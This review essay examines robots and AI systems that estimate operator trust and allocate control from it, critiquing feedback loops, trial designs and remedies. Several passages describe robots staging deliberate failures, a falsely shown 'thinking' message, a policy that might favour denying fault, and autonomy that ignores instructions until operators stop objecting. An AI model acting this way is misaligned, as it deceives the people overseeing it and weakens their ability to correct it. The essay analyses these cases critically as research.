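### Autonomy that discourages objections

The search and rescue robots designed by Li and Zhang create a more direct form of this loop. They ignore conflicting instructions more often when they infer more trust, and someone who expects to be ignored has less reason to send an instruction.

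In the earlier example with 12 points at stake and a cost of 1.2 points, stepping in was worthwhile only for an operator at least 0.1 more likely to succeed than the robot. If sending an instruction costs the same and the robot ignores a fraction L of instructions, the required advantage becomes 0.1 / (1 − L):

| Share of instructions ignored | Advantage needed before an instruction is worth sending |
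|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 |

An operator with an advantage of 0.25 would write to a robot that ignored half of her instructions but would stop writing if it ignored 70%, even if her opinion of its judgement hadn't changed. If the estimator then treats her silence as trust, it will increase the robot's autonomy further and make writing even less worthwhile.

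One version of Li and Zhang's model uses the time between messages, so silence counts as evidence about the operator's trust. How the model interprets silence depends on how she behaved in the practice games. If she wrote less to the robot she trusted, silence raises the estimate, which gives the robot more autonomy and reinforces the loop. If she wrote more to that robot, perhaps because she was coordinating closely with it, silence lowers the estimate and the robot becomes more obedient again. The practice games kept each robot's autonomy fixed, so they couldn't show how she would write to a robot whose obedience changed in response to her messages.

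### Learning about a system while controlling it

Control engineers faced a similar problem long before trust estimators existed. They often want to learn how a chemical plant or an engine responds to its inputs from records made while a controller was choosing those inputs. *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1977) analyses when this is possible.

A small example with trust shows the difficulty. Suppose trust changes like this:

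next trust = a × trust + b × autonomy + random variation

Here a describes how well trust persists and b how much autonomy affects it. Now suppose the machine always sets autonomy to f × trust, as in Li and Zhang's proportional rule. Substituting this into the first equation gives:

next trust = (a + b × f) × trust + random variation

However long the machine runs, designers can estimate only the sum a + b × f from its log. If f is 0.5 and the sum is 0.9, a could be 0.9 and b zero, meaning autonomy has no effect on trust, or a and b could both be 0.6, meaning trust fades quickly and autonomy restores it. Both explanations fit the log equally well, but they would lead designers to build very different machines.

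Changing the controller resolves the ambiguity. Setting f to 0.3 would leave the sum at 0.9 under the first explanation and lower it to 0.78 under the second. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström showed more generally that ordinary fitting methods can identify a system under feedback, provided that the models considered include the true one and the inputs vary enough. The variation can come from an outside signal, from switching between controllers, or from a single controller that is complicated enough.

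Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, use a condition of this kind in a model of trust. The model treats the supervisor and the machine as a closed loop and predicts the next level of trust from present trust, the machine's performance and an environmental factor. Trust can respond differently to good and bad performance. To fit the model to data from 51 people who supervised a simulated search for survivors, they assume that the recorded values of these three inputs are not combinations of one another.

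Feedback can violate that assumption. If a machine adjusted its performance in exact proportion to trust, the performance and trust records would differ only in scale, and no calculation could separate the effect of performance from the persistence of trust. If the machine always performed equally well, performance would be indistinguishable from the environment factor, which stays constant within a session.

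The control engineering result therefore applies to trust in that estimating trust also requires variation, but its guarantees transfer less well. They mostly concern linear systems whose inputs and outputs engineers can measure, and trust is hidden unless someone asks about it. Williams and colleagues ask through questionnaires and updates during the task, then aim to reduce the number of questions. Mangalindan and colleagues infer trust from behaviour alone, so they rely more heavily on having the right model.

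### Outcomes that nobody sees

The robot's decision to ask for help also determines what is logged. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this the selective labels problem. In their standard example, bail, a court learns whether a defendant will miss a hearing only if a judge releases that defendant, so the records cannot show directly what the detained defendants would have done.

Judges also see things that the records leave out, such as how a defendant behaves in court. Released and detained defendants with identical files may therefore differ, and an algorithm that learned only from released defendants could misjudge detained ones. Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a way to evaluate such algorithms when courts assign cases at random to judges who vary in leniency. They start with the people the most lenient judge released and let the algorithm remove those it rates riskiest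 until it has detained as many people as a stricter judge would. They can then compare its failure rate with the stricter judge's without guessing at missing outcomes.

In the shelf task, when the robot didn't try an object, the log can't show whether the operator would have interrupted it. The robot made all its attempts while its belief was above 0.73. If the designers used the log to estimate how often operators interrupt, the result would describe only operators whom the robot already thought trusting.

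The shelf robot's choice depends only on its belief and the difficulty of the shelf, and the log contains everything that went into the belief. Unlike in the bail records, no unrecorded impression influences which cases are missing, so a designer who has the log can account for the selection.

But the operator's interruptions leave a second gap in the data that is harder to account for. When the operator interrupts, nobody sees whether the robot would have succeeded, and the operator may have stepped in because of something on the video feed that the log doesn't contain. Suppose a robot would succeed with 75% of hard objects if left alone, and its operator stops half of the attempts that would fail and none that would succeed. The robot then succeeds in 86% of the attempts that go ahead. If designers increased its autonomy because of that record, and the operator then had less time to step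 in, the success rate would drop back towards 75%.

This could not happen in the published experiment because the computer decided at random whether an attempt succeeded. The operator stepped in before the attempt began, so they had no visible mistake to react to. In a real warehouse, good supervision would make the robot look better than it is.

### Estimators that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that alter what they predict, such as a traffic forecast that changes traffic when drivers respond to it. The paper defines a model as stable if it is the best available model for the data that its own use produces. It proves that repeatedly retraining a model on such data converges to a single stable model if the measure of error is well behaved and the data respond only weakly to changes in the model. Under those conditions,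 the stable model is also close to the best possible one.

A stable model can still be wrong when the conditions fail. Suppose a simplified shelf robot keeps only a forecast of how often the operator will interrupt when it tries hard objects. It tries them only if the forecast is below 20%, the break-even rate in the experiment's scoring. The operator would actually interrupt 6% of the time. If the robot starts with a forecast of 15%, it tries some objects, sees few interruptions and corrects the forecast to about 6%. If it starts at 25%, it always asks for help, so it never logs an attempt that could prove the forecast wrong.

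Both forecasts fit the data they produce, so where the robot ends up depends on where it started. The proof by Perdomo and colleagues doesn't cover this robot, because a tiny change in the forecast around 20% switches it from trying every hard object to trying none. The shelf robot of Mangalindan and colleagues has a similar jump at its threshold. It also differs from the proof's setting because its designers did not retrain it during use, and because trust carries over from one object to the next, whereas Perdomo and colleagues assume that the data depend only on the model currently in use.

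Their central idea does apply to the behaviour rule, however, because operators may learn how the robot works. In the first experiment the robot asked for help at random, so an interruption had no effect on later requests. In the second, an interruption at a hard object led to two to five requests. An operator who disliked the joystick would therefore have had a reason to let a doubtful attempt go ahead. Each request earned a point and interruptions earned nothing, so an operator who expected the robot to fail would have had a reason to interrupt early.

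As far as Mangalindan and colleagues describe, nobody told the participants how the robot's policy worked, and most people may not work it out over 40 objects. Warehouse staff who spent months with the robot probably would. The fitted figures of 94% and 43% would then no longer match their behavior, even if their trust had not changed.

### When a correct model is enough

Designers have a good reply to many of these worries. Feedback does not in itself bias an estimator that has a correct model of the operator and knows how the machine chooses its actions. The probability of a complete log is a product of two parts:

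P(log) = P(the robot's choices, given the log so far) × P(the operator's acts and the outcomes, given the robot's choices)

Only the second part depends on the unknown facts about the operator, such as how often distrustful people interrupt. The robot's rule affects the first part, which therefore drops out when a fitting algorithm compares possible values of those facts, so designers can fit the model to a log made under feedback with the same method they would use for a random experiment.

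This argument requires that the log contain everything that influenced the robot's choices. Suppose a shift manager switches the robot to manual whenever an operator looks tired, but the log records only that the robot stopped trying hard objects. The first part then depends on how tired the operator looks, which is connected with the operator's behaviour, so it no longer drops out.

The model of the operator must also be correct, including the causes of intervention other than trust. Designers can ordinarily find a missing cause by noticing that the model predicts badly. But when the trust estimate sets the autonomy, the robot avoids the situations that would best test its predictions, so an error can go unnoticed for longer. For example, if the model omits workload and the operator intervenes less during a busy week, the model might estimate that trust has recovered, and the robot would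 then act on that estimate.

Finally, the robot's choices must vary enough to tell the possible explanations apart. A log from the trust-aware shelf robot would lack this variation, because any fault at a hard object pushes the belief below the threshold, and the robot never goes straight on to try the next one. Designers therefore could not compare operators who received requests after a fault with operators who received none. If trust came back, they would have to rely on the rest of the model to decide whether the requests had restored it or it had recovered by itself. The robot could supply the missing cases by deliberately attempting hard objects while the belief is below the threshold.

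The first experiment had this variation because its requests were random, so an estimator can use the 0.13 without bias from feedback. But the uncertainty in the 0.13 is larger than the number itself, because few requests were informative. The 33 operators received about 330 requests at hard objects in all, and only those made while trust was low could show whether a request restores trust.

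## Does allocating control by inferred trust improve results?

A trust estimator could be worth using despite its weaknesses if robots with one get better results than robots without. Two trials provide some support for this. The table-clearing robot of Chen and colleagues and the shelf robot of Mangalindan and colleagues both scored higher when they used an estimate of trust. However, each was compared only with a robot that went for the riskiest objects regardless of how people reacted. Neither trial included a simpler way of avoiding interruptions.

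### The table-clearing trials

Chen and colleagues ran their comparison twice, once online with 201 people who watched videos and once in a laboratory with 20 people who worked beside a real robot arm. Each person worked with one of two robots, neither of which dropped anything. The trust-aware robot took the bottles first, then the can of fish and finally the wine glass. The comparison robot, whose model of people did not include trust, started with the glass and ended with the bottles.

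Teams with the trust-aware robot earned significantly more points in both trials, because people intervened less. Online, the intervention rate was 31% lower for the glass and 54% lower for the can. With the real arm, it was 71% lower for the glass, and nobody stopped the trust-aware robot from taking the can. Each laboratory group had ten people, so the 71% must mean that seven people intervened at the glass in the comparison group and two in the trust-aware group. A gap that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the evidence for the glass is weaker than the 71% figure makes it look. The evidence for the difference in points, which covers all five objects, was stronger (p = 0.004).

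Because the robots always succeeded, every intervention on the glass or the can lost the team points. Anything that made people intervene less, such as a stop button that was hard to reach, would have raised the score.

People's trust ratings, which the robot did not use, showed no significant difference in average trust between the two groups. Interventions can still fall when the average stays the same, because what matters is trust at the moment the robot reaches for the glass. Chen and colleagues found that a success raised trust more when it came early. People who let the comparison robot take the glass first therefore gained a lot of trust immediately, which offset the caution of those who had stopped it. These invented ratings show how the averages could match:

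| Order | Trust before object 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass last | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| Glass first | 4.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.8 |

The first group faces the decision about the glass with trust at 5.6 and the second with trust at 4.0.

The new order could also have worked without any change in trust. People may object less as a task goes on because they get used to watching, as the testers of coding agents did when they refused fewer and fewer dangerous commands. A robot that leaves its risky objects until last would then face fewer objections to moving them.

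If every participant saw the order that Chen and colleagues describe, a robot with no trust estimator that always took the bottles first would have scored the same. The comparison robot had almost no reason to choose a different order. Its model gave each object a fixed chance of intervention, so order affected its expected total only through a discount of 1% per step. Even if nobody intervened, that discount would favour taking the glass first by only about 0.1 points out of 8. The trials therefore show that the order of the objects matters and that a model that includes trust can find a good order, but not that the robot needs to estimate anyone's trust while it works.

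Chen and colleagues' other evidence is that their rule for predicting interventions matched people's choices slightly better with trust than without it. But the rule without trust kept a person's belief in the robot constant, however many objects the robot had cleared or dropped, so the result shows only that a changing belief predicts interventions better than a constant one. A rule that used the number of objects handled so far instead of trust would also let the belief change during the task, and might have fitted as well.

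The data could support that comparison because the robot always succeeded in one session and failed with high probability in the other. If people just relax over time, interventions should fall in both sessions, but if trust is the cause, they should fall in the session where the robot succeeded and rise in the other.

### The shelf robot against a robot that never asked

Mangalindan and colleagues tested their policy on 20 new people and analysed 18, excluding two for the same reasons as in the first experiment, such as inattention. Each person supervised the robot through two blocks of 40 objects, half of them hard. In one block the robot used its trust threshold to decide when to ask for help, and in the other it ignored trust. The median score was 84 with the threshold and 69 without. Average trust on a questionnaire was 44 before the experiment, 44.9 after the block without the threshold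 and 50.7 after the block with it.

The comparison robot, which ignored trust, never asked for help. Mangalindan and colleagues derived this rule from the first experiment, in which operators interrupted 18% of attempts at hard objects. At that rate, an attempt earns 1.02 points on average and a request for help earns 1. But the statistical error in the interruption rate could change the average for an attempt by about 0.02 points, so the data hardly favoured either option. A robot that always asked for help with hard objects would have been an equally reasonable comparison. Operators would have had no reason to interrupt it at those objects, and it would never have dropped one.

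The expected scores also make the published gap hard to explain. With the success rates and interruption probabilities from the first experiment, a block of 40 objects should earn roughly the following:

| What happens at the 20 hard objects | Expected score for the block |
|---|---|
| Robot always asks for help | 76 |
| Robot always tries, and operators interrupt 18% of attempts | 76 |
| Robot always tries, and every operator has high trust throughout | 79 |
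| Robot always tries, and nobody ever interrupts | 81 |

Under the fitted model, a hard object earns at most about 1.18 points on average, so no policy should beat the never-asking robot by more than about 3 points, but the medians differ by 15. The trust-aware robot's median of 84 is also more than any policy would earn on average if the success rates stayed the same, so that robot probably had some luck. Luck with drops moves one person's score by about 13 points and the median of 18 people by about 4, so luck could account for part of the gap but probably not all.

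Operators may have interrupted the never-asking robot much more than the model predicted. A score of 69 would fit an interruption rate of nearly half of the hard attempts, whereas the fitted model predicts about a fifth. Mangalindan and colleagues also report that the trust-aware robot collected more objects on its own than the never-asking robot did. Their own probabilities imply the opposite, with the trust-aware robot collecting about 8 hard objects in a block and the never-asking robot about 12, which is further evidence of many interruptions. In the first experiment the robot had asked for help with a third of hard objects at random, and people may react differently to a robot that tries everything. If so, the never-asking robot was following a rule based on an interruption rate that its own behaviour had changed.

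Two simple rules would have been informative baselines. One asks for help with a fixed share of hard objects, say a third, chosen at random. The other asks for help with the next four hard objects after any drop or interruption, then tries again. The second rule is close to what the trust-aware robot does, and if it scored as well, designers could replace the trust estimate with a counter.

The higher questionnaire trust has a similar explanation. Operators answered 14 questions, such as what percentage of the time the robot will be dependable, malfunction or have errors. If operators behaved as the model describes, the never-asking robot would drop about four hard objects in a block and the trust-aware robot two or three. Operators may have rated the trust-aware robot higher because they saw it fail less, but a robot that always asked for help would also have failed less than the never-asking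 robot.

The difference in trust between the two robots has p = 0.034, and the rise in trust from before the experiment to after the trust-aware block has p = 0.055. Mangalindan and colleagues compared the scores with a test meant for two separate groups, although the same people worked with both robots. The reported p-value of 0.0007 is therefore only approximate, though a test that paired each person's two scores might have shown an even clearer difference.

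### Smaller trials and stronger comparisons

The follow-up by Mangalindan and Srivastava, in which operators also kept a pointer inside a moving ball, used the same kind of baseline and had only five participants. The median score was 65.75 with the new policy and 57 with a robot that never asked, and most of the five did better with the new policy. If the two robots were equally good, four or more of the five would still do better with the new one about one time in five.

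Operators interrupted the new robot 16 times and the never-asking robot 23 times. Each request for help removes one opportunity to interrupt, so if the new robot asked for help with 30% of the hard objects, operators could have interrupted the remaining attempts at the same rate. The new robot also asked for help with a hard object whenever engagement with the ball was low, whatever the level of trust. The trial had no version that used engagement alone, so it can't show whether the trust estimate contributed anything.

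Li and Zhang compared their adaptive search and rescue robots with robots whose autonomy was set to match the trust each person reported after practice and then stayed fixed. The 16 participants avoided a gas explosion significantly more often with the adaptive robots, succeeding in almost every game, and sent fewer commands. All 16 preferred the adaptive robots. Successful games took about as long with either kind.

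Unlike the others, the adaptive robots adjusted their autonomy to inferred trust, but they also explained decisions, asked for confirmation and tried to repair trust. Li and Zhang attribute the results to both differences, because the repair methods let the robots keep working with high autonomy. Participants had reported little trust at first, so the fixed robots often had to follow instructions that conflicted with their own information about the leak. A robot with a constant high level of autonomy, or a fixed robot that explained itself, might have prevented as many explosions.

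Some more recent studies also lack a stronger comparison. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) describes a controller for an autonomous car that merges into traffic and adapts to what the other driver believes about it. In the study with human drivers, participants encountered three versions of the controller 20 times each and rated their trust and comfort. The study included no competing method because an earlier simulation had found no difference between one version and a rival (p = 1.000). That result does not prove that the two methods are equally good, and simulated drivers may not react as people do.

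*Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) uses a contextual bandit to indicate when a person should leave a decision to an AI system and when to make it alone. A contextual bandit is an algorithm that chooses among options according to the situation and learns from the reward each choice brings. The indicator earned higher rewards on all the data sets, but the data came from earlier studies whose participants had never seen it. The results therefore cannot show whether people would follow the indicator, or how their behaviour would change if they did.

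*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) reports a stronger comparison. Participants answered 30 questions with advice from an AI system and rated their trust in it from 0 to 10 after each one. Some were members of the public who answered science questions, and others were doctors who diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. One group never saw explanations, a second always saw an explanation that supported the AI's answer, and a third saw one only when their trust had fallen below 5. Each group had 30 people for the science questions and 20 for the diagnoses.

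When trust was low, explanations in the third group improved the accuracy of final decisions by 10–19% over no explanation. Always showing explanations brought smaller gains and made the doctors less accurate. In a similar experiment, people saw reasons to doubt the AI's answer when their trust was above 8, which reduced their acceptance of wrong answers by 10–23%. Choosing when to help based on trust can therefore work better than never or always helping. But Srinivasan and Thomason tested the statistical significance of the gain only against the group without explanations. They also had no group that saw explanations equally often at random moments, so people may have paid attention to the explanations mainly because they were rare.

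These systems did not infer trust, however, because people reported it after every question. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried several ways of inferring it from the interactions alone, including trained models, but none accurately identified when trust was low or high. The best-controlled evidence for adapting to trust thus comes from a system that asked people about it. Inference may work better for robots, where an interruption can be stronger evidence about trust than an answer to a quiz question.

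A more personal model of the operator does not always help either. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, 2023) studied teams of one person and one robot that searched a town for threats. All the robots planned with a model that included trust. Some also learned each person's values, and one kind adopted those values as its own. When the robot started with a good guess about people's values, adopting each person's values did not seem to improve trust or team performance. This result concerns learned values, so it is not direct evidence against trust estimates, but it suggests that trials should compare a personal trust estimate with a good average one.

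### Is it enough to predict interventions?

The best defence of trust estimators is that they can help a robot plan even if they don't measure trust. A robot choosing its next action needs to know how likely the operator is to step in, and that could depend on everything that has happened so far. In the table-clearing task, where each object ends in a success, a failure or an intervention, there are already 81 possible sequences of outcomes before the fifth object. In the grocery-shelving task, there would be far too many to plan for after 39 objects. Chen and colleagues therefore treat trust as "a compact approximation of the interaction history". If one number summarizes that history well enough to predict the next intervention, the robot can plan with it, whether it represents trust, patience or something else.

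In *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, Feng (2026) similarly allows that a single hidden trust state may be enough for several functions of a car that talks to its driver, provided that the model adjusts for each function and predicts the choices that matter. Separate trust estimates for each function are worth adding only if they explain important differences that refitting the simpler model would miss.

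Much of the research makes little practical distinction between trust and reliance. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers treat trust calibration and appropriate reliance as different concepts but measure them in largely the same way, for example by counting how often people follow an AI's predictions. A typical experiment makes a machine more or less trustworthy and records how much people rely on it, so its results would be the same if the outcome were called "reliance" instead of "trust".

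This defence works when a robot keeps doing the same job for similar operators with the same set of actions. But predictions that are accurate under one policy can fail under another, as may have happened when the shelf robot stopped asking for help. The meaning of the hidden state also matters when designers want to use it for more than choosing among familiar actions.

**Transfer to a new task.** Suppose a warehouse moves a supervisor from the shelf robot to the same company's pallet truck, which has a stop button and no joystick. Her estimated trust in the shelf robot was low. If she distrusts the company's robots, the truck should start cautiously. If she merely liked steering the arm herself, the estimate is irrelevant to the truck. Both explanations could fit her record at the shelves equally well, so accurately predicting her behavior there would not show the designers which is correct.

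Chen and colleagues suggest that a trust model from one task might transfer to a related one, but leave this to future work. Feng warns that results from a route-planning study do not show that the same model works for driving. A driver may follow a car's advice about routes and still refuse to let it handle a difficult manoeuvre.

Suppose the shelf robot asked for help after an interruption and told the operator on screen that it was asking because she did not trust it. The robot's estimated probability that her trust is high would be 0.57 at that point, so by its own estimate the explanation would have only a 43% chance of being true. If the estimate were just below the threshold of 0.73, the chance would be about 27%. The robot is right to ask in both cases because even a moderate risk of interruption makes asking worthwhile, not because the operator distrusts it. It would be accurate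 to tell her that the robot was asking because she had stopped it at the last hard shelf, and she could check that against her own memory. That message would also be safer if her manager could read the log.

Prediction is least sufficient when a robot tries to change the operator's hidden state. Explaining a past failure might restore trust, but it would do little for an operator who intervenes because the joystick is within easy reach. A designer who wants to change the state therefore needs to know what causes it.

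*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) fits the same type of model as the one behind the shelf robot and compares ways of protecting or repairing trust. It estimates that a long explanation works best for repairing low trust, while denial works best for preventing a loss of trust after a failure. Li and Zhang's list of repair strategies defines denial as acknowledging an error but claiming not to be at fault. A policy that uses the model to manage trust is planned but has not yet been trialled. If its only goal were to keep the hidden state high, it would favour denial after a failure, even when the robot was at fault and the operator had good reason to watch it more closely.

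Chen and colleagues explored the opposite case, a robot that lowers trust by dropping bottles on purpose so that people will step in at the wine glass. They tested this only in simulation, with people who behaved as the fitted model predicts. Over 10,000 runs, the robot that maximized performance averaged −1.36 points and a robot that maximized trust averaged −1.65. Chen and colleagues assume that a deliberate drop affects people as an ordinary one does, and that people do not expect the robot to deceive them. Someone who realized the drops were deliberate might lose confidence in the robot's honesty as well as its grip, and the model has no separate variable for confidence in its honesty.

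Srinivasan and Thomason tested a mildly deceptive message on real people. When trust was low, the screen showed for ten seconds that the AI was thinking, although it was doing no extra reasoning. The message did not improve decisions or make people's reliance more appropriate. Making people with high trust wait ten seconds before they could accept the AI's answer did help. This delay gave them time to think and made no false claim about the system.

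Feng raises a related concern that a pleasant conversation with the car after a driving error might make the driver willing to rely on it again before it drives any better. A model that predicted interventions would classify this as successful trust repair. But *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* reports a definition under which trust in automation is appropriate only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. The driver's trust would not meet that condition, and a record of fewer interventions could not show this.

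## How can the circularity be reduced or tested?

To reduce definitional circularity, designers need evidence about trust, such as ratings or stated reasons, that does not come from the operator's interventions. To reduce feedback circularity, they need some allocation decisions that do not depend on the trust estimate. Researchers have tried most of these remedies separately, but seldom on a machine that was allocating control by its own trust estimate.

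### Probing the operator's trust

A probe is an action that a machine takes partly to learn something. After an interruption, the shelf robot could try a hard object early, instead of asking for help four times, and see whether the operator stops it. At its belief of 0.57, an attempt earns 0.90 points on average and a request earns 1, so the probe gives up a tenth of a point. By Bayes' rule, the operator's act alone would move the belief to 0.74 if she did not interrupt and to 0.12 if she did. Mangalindan and colleagues did not try this, and it would work only if their printed formula included the behaviour term.

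The planner that Chen and colleagues built chose a probe without instructions to do so when it tested people with the can of fish, in the simulated version where the robot is likely to drop the wine glass. Suppose one person gives the robot a 90% chance of success with any object and another gives it 50%. Under the fitted behaviour rule, the second person is 1.1 times as likely as the first to stop the robot at a bottle, 3.7 times as likely at the can and 6.7 times as likely at the glass. (A bottle is worth only 0.3 points in this version.)

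The robot would therefore learn the most about the person's trust by trying to take the glass, but it would probably break the glass if the person let it. The can is a compromise, because a machine learns about trust only when the operator has something to lose.

The robot's deliberate fumbles with the bottles don't test the person's trust, because almost no one's reaction to a dropped bottle depends on how much they trust the robot. The robot lowers its trust estimate after a drop only because its model predicts that drops reduce trust. If that prediction is wrong for this person, the error won't show until the robot moves on to the glass.

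Intentional failure is also deceptive, because a person who sees the robot fumble a bottle it could have held will take this as evidence of a weak grip. An early attempt at a hard object is not deceptive in this way, since it shows what the robot can do, and a company can tell operators in advance that the robot will sometimes make such attempts.

Chen and colleagues only simulated the fumbles, but *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019) tested a deliberate error on people. Each participant shared control of a pendulum with a robot, which unbalanced it at the start to draw them into the task. Participants spent more time controlling the pendulum with this robot than with one that did not reason about their trust. The experiment shows that a staged error can change behaviour, but not whether people would accept the error if they knew it was deliberate.

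Planners can also manipulate people without anyone intending it. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) found this in a robot whose model assumed that distrustful people do the opposite of what it recommends. Adding a reward for gaining trust corrected the behaviour. Influence may reduce trust even when it works. In the merging study of *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, drivers gave a median trust rating of 2 to a car that only tried to influence them, 3 to one that adapted its influence, and 5 to one designed to keep their trust. But they also exploited the last car's tendency to give way.

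### Letting chance make some of the decisions

A planner that is confident in a wrong estimate will not probe. Designers can randomize a small share of decisions so that the machine makes some attempts regardless of its estimate.

Suppose a warehouse logs 2,000 hard objects at which the shelf robot's belief that the operator had high trust was about 0.57. Normally the robot would ask for help with all of them, and the designers would learn nothing about trust from the log. If the robot instead tries a random 5% of them, it makes 100 attempts. Operators with high trust interrupt 6% of attempts and those with low trust interrupt 57%, so if the belief is right, operators should interrupt 0.57 × 0.06 + 0.43 × 0.57, or 28%, of the 100. If 90% of the operators have high trust, they will interrupt only 11%. With 100 attempts spread over many operators, chance would move the count by about 4 or 5,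 so the designers could easily tell 11 interruptions from 28.

If the belief of 0.57 is right, the check's 100 attempts lose about 10 points in total, compared with the 2,000 points that requests would have earned on the same 2,000 objects. If trust is higher than 0.57, the attempts gain points.

A count of 11 would show that something in the model is wrong, but not what. It could mean that 90% of operators have high trust, or that the belief of 0.57 is right and distrustful operators interrupt only 18% of attempts instead of 57%. Designers would need trust ratings from the same moments to choose between these explanations, because randomization addresses feedback circularity but not definitional circularity.

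The robot must also log the probability of each random choice. If it tries every object when its belief is high and one in twenty when its belief is low, each low-belief attempt must count twenty times in an estimate of how operators behave overall. The robot should randomize only between acceptable options. It might vary whether it asks for help with tins of soup, but not with bottles of bleach above a customer's head, so the estimate stays untested where a mistake would be most serious.

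Researchers who study health apps and similar tools already randomize in this way. In a micro-randomized trial, a program randomizes each person's treatment at every point where it could act. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Walton, Collins and colleagues, 2020) discusses how to design one.

Trust researchers have mostly randomized only before putting the estimator in control. Chen and colleagues had the robot act at random in half of their data-collection trials, and the shelf robot's first experiment used random requests. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) did the same for AI advice. While 142 people made decisions about exercise prescriptions, a program chose at random among four kinds of assistance. They used the data to learn when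 to give each kind, then tested the resulting policies on 316 people and later on 964. The policies designed for accuracy led to better decisions than any other type of support.

A random pilot phase cannot show how operators behave once the machine responds to them, so some randomization should continue during use.

Designers can also test for feedback by adding a little random noise to a system's predictions and checking whether its later predictions depend on that noise. If they do, the system is influencing its own inputs. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues describe this method in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (2013) and piloted it on a predictive system in a search engine. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) simulated a simple case over 52 time steps and also used the noise to estimate the feedback and approximately remove it.

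The method would suit Li and Zhang's search and rescue robots, whose autonomy is proportional to estimated trust, since any noise in the estimate would change how they act. Noise of 0.02 would change what the shelf robot does only if the belief was within 0.02 of the threshold.

### Asking about trust now and then

Occasional trust ratings address definitional circularity directly, because they are evidence of trust that does not come from interventions. Operators can also still give them when the machine has withdrawn and there is nothing to interrupt.

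Williams and colleagues use their trust model as an observer, an algorithm that reconstructs a hidden quantity from measured ones. The model uses one set of coefficients when the machine performs worse than expected and another when it performs as expected or better. They measure performance as the recent rate of finding survivors, compared with a benchmark based on the whole session.

The interface uses event-triggered sampling for the number of survivors found and the supervisor's changes to the robots' formation, recording a new value only when it has changed enough since the last one. Participants filled in a 14-question trust scale before each session, and during the session they reported whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same, in steps of 5 percentage points. If 45 seconds passed without a report, the simulation paused. At that minimum rate, an eight-hour shift would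 require 640 reports, far more than the minimal self-reporting that Williams and colleagues aim for.

Assigning each new supervisor to a group with known coefficients might reduce the number of reports needed. One study found three such groups, labelled ambivalent (59% of participants), pessimistic (33%) and optimistic (8%). In each group, the largest prediction error was smaller than the largest error of a single model for everyone. However, this comparison favours small groups, because the largest of a few errors will usually be smaller than the largest of many. The optimistic group had only about four of the 51 participants.

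The assumption Williams and colleagues make about variation in the data rules out only an exact overlap between trust and performance, and a near overlap would still make the coefficients unreliable. In the pessimistic group, the coefficient for performance is negative in both sets, so better performance lowers predicted trust within each set. Some people may respond like that, but a fit can also produce this result when the inputs vary too little. They have not yet used the observer to adjust the machine's behaviour, which they leave to future work, so nobody knows yet how it performs under feedback.

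Shorter questionnaires would make trust ratings quicker to collect. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a three-question version of a standard 12-question trust scale. Scores on the short version changed when researchers changed how trustworthy the system was, and they predicted people's intention to rely on the system.

*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) proposes asking people before the task, at fixed checkpoints or after controlled failures, and comparing their answers with a record of when they handed over control. For an estimator, asking is most useful when the trust estimate is near the threshold, because the answer could change what the robot does. But if the estimate determines when to ask, ratings come only from operators whose estimated trust is uncertain, and an estimate that is wrong but has low uncertainty goes unchecked.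 Some questions should therefore come at random times.

Collecting trust ratings only during development does not solve the circularity problem. The driving model in *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) is trained on trust ratings, then estimates trust and takeovers without them. If drivers' trust later begins to respond differently, there are no new ratings to reveal the change.

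### Gaze, physiology and response time

Sensors could provide evidence of trust without interrupting the operator, even while the robot is asking for help. *Multi-Modal Machine Learning for Early Trust Prediction in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) predicted trust from facial images and skin conductance. Data from three to six seconds before a decision gave better predictions than data from the last three seconds.

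But what these signals measure depends on what researchers train and test them against. An algorithm trained to predict whether people will follow a machine's advice predicts reliance, and calling its output trust brings back the definitional circularity. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) avoids this by training on explicit feedback. A robot arm varied three features of its movement, and participants' responses showed whether each change had raised or lowered their trust.

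Physiological signals also respond to things other than trust. In *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025), people who received high-risk information before watching an automated drive were more physiologically aroused at the start. The study suggests this may reflect more cautious trust, but ordinary nervousness could produce the same response. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) notes that the link between physiology and trust is complex, and instead uses a 14-question scale at five points in the experiment, with behaviour as a secondary check.

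A signal should pass two tests before an estimator uses it. It should change with each person's trust ratings when the machine becomes less reliable, and it should stay the same when only the workload changes. Response time especially needs the second test, since busy operators are slow to respond however much they trust the machine.

### Recording why the operator stepped in

A machine could ask the operator to choose a reason after each takeover, such as "I expected it to fail", "I was faster" or "the rules require it". Suppose trusting operators interrupt 6% of the shelf robot's hard attempts and distrustful operators interrupt 57%, and that both groups interrupt 5% for reasons unrelated to trust. Expected failures would then account for 1 percentage point of the trusting operators' interruptions and 52 points of the distrustful operators'. If the robot starts with a 0.82 probability that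 the operator trusts it, an interruption without a reason lowers that probability to 0.32. If she says she expected a failure, it falls to 0.08, and if she gives an unrelated reason, it stays at 0.82.

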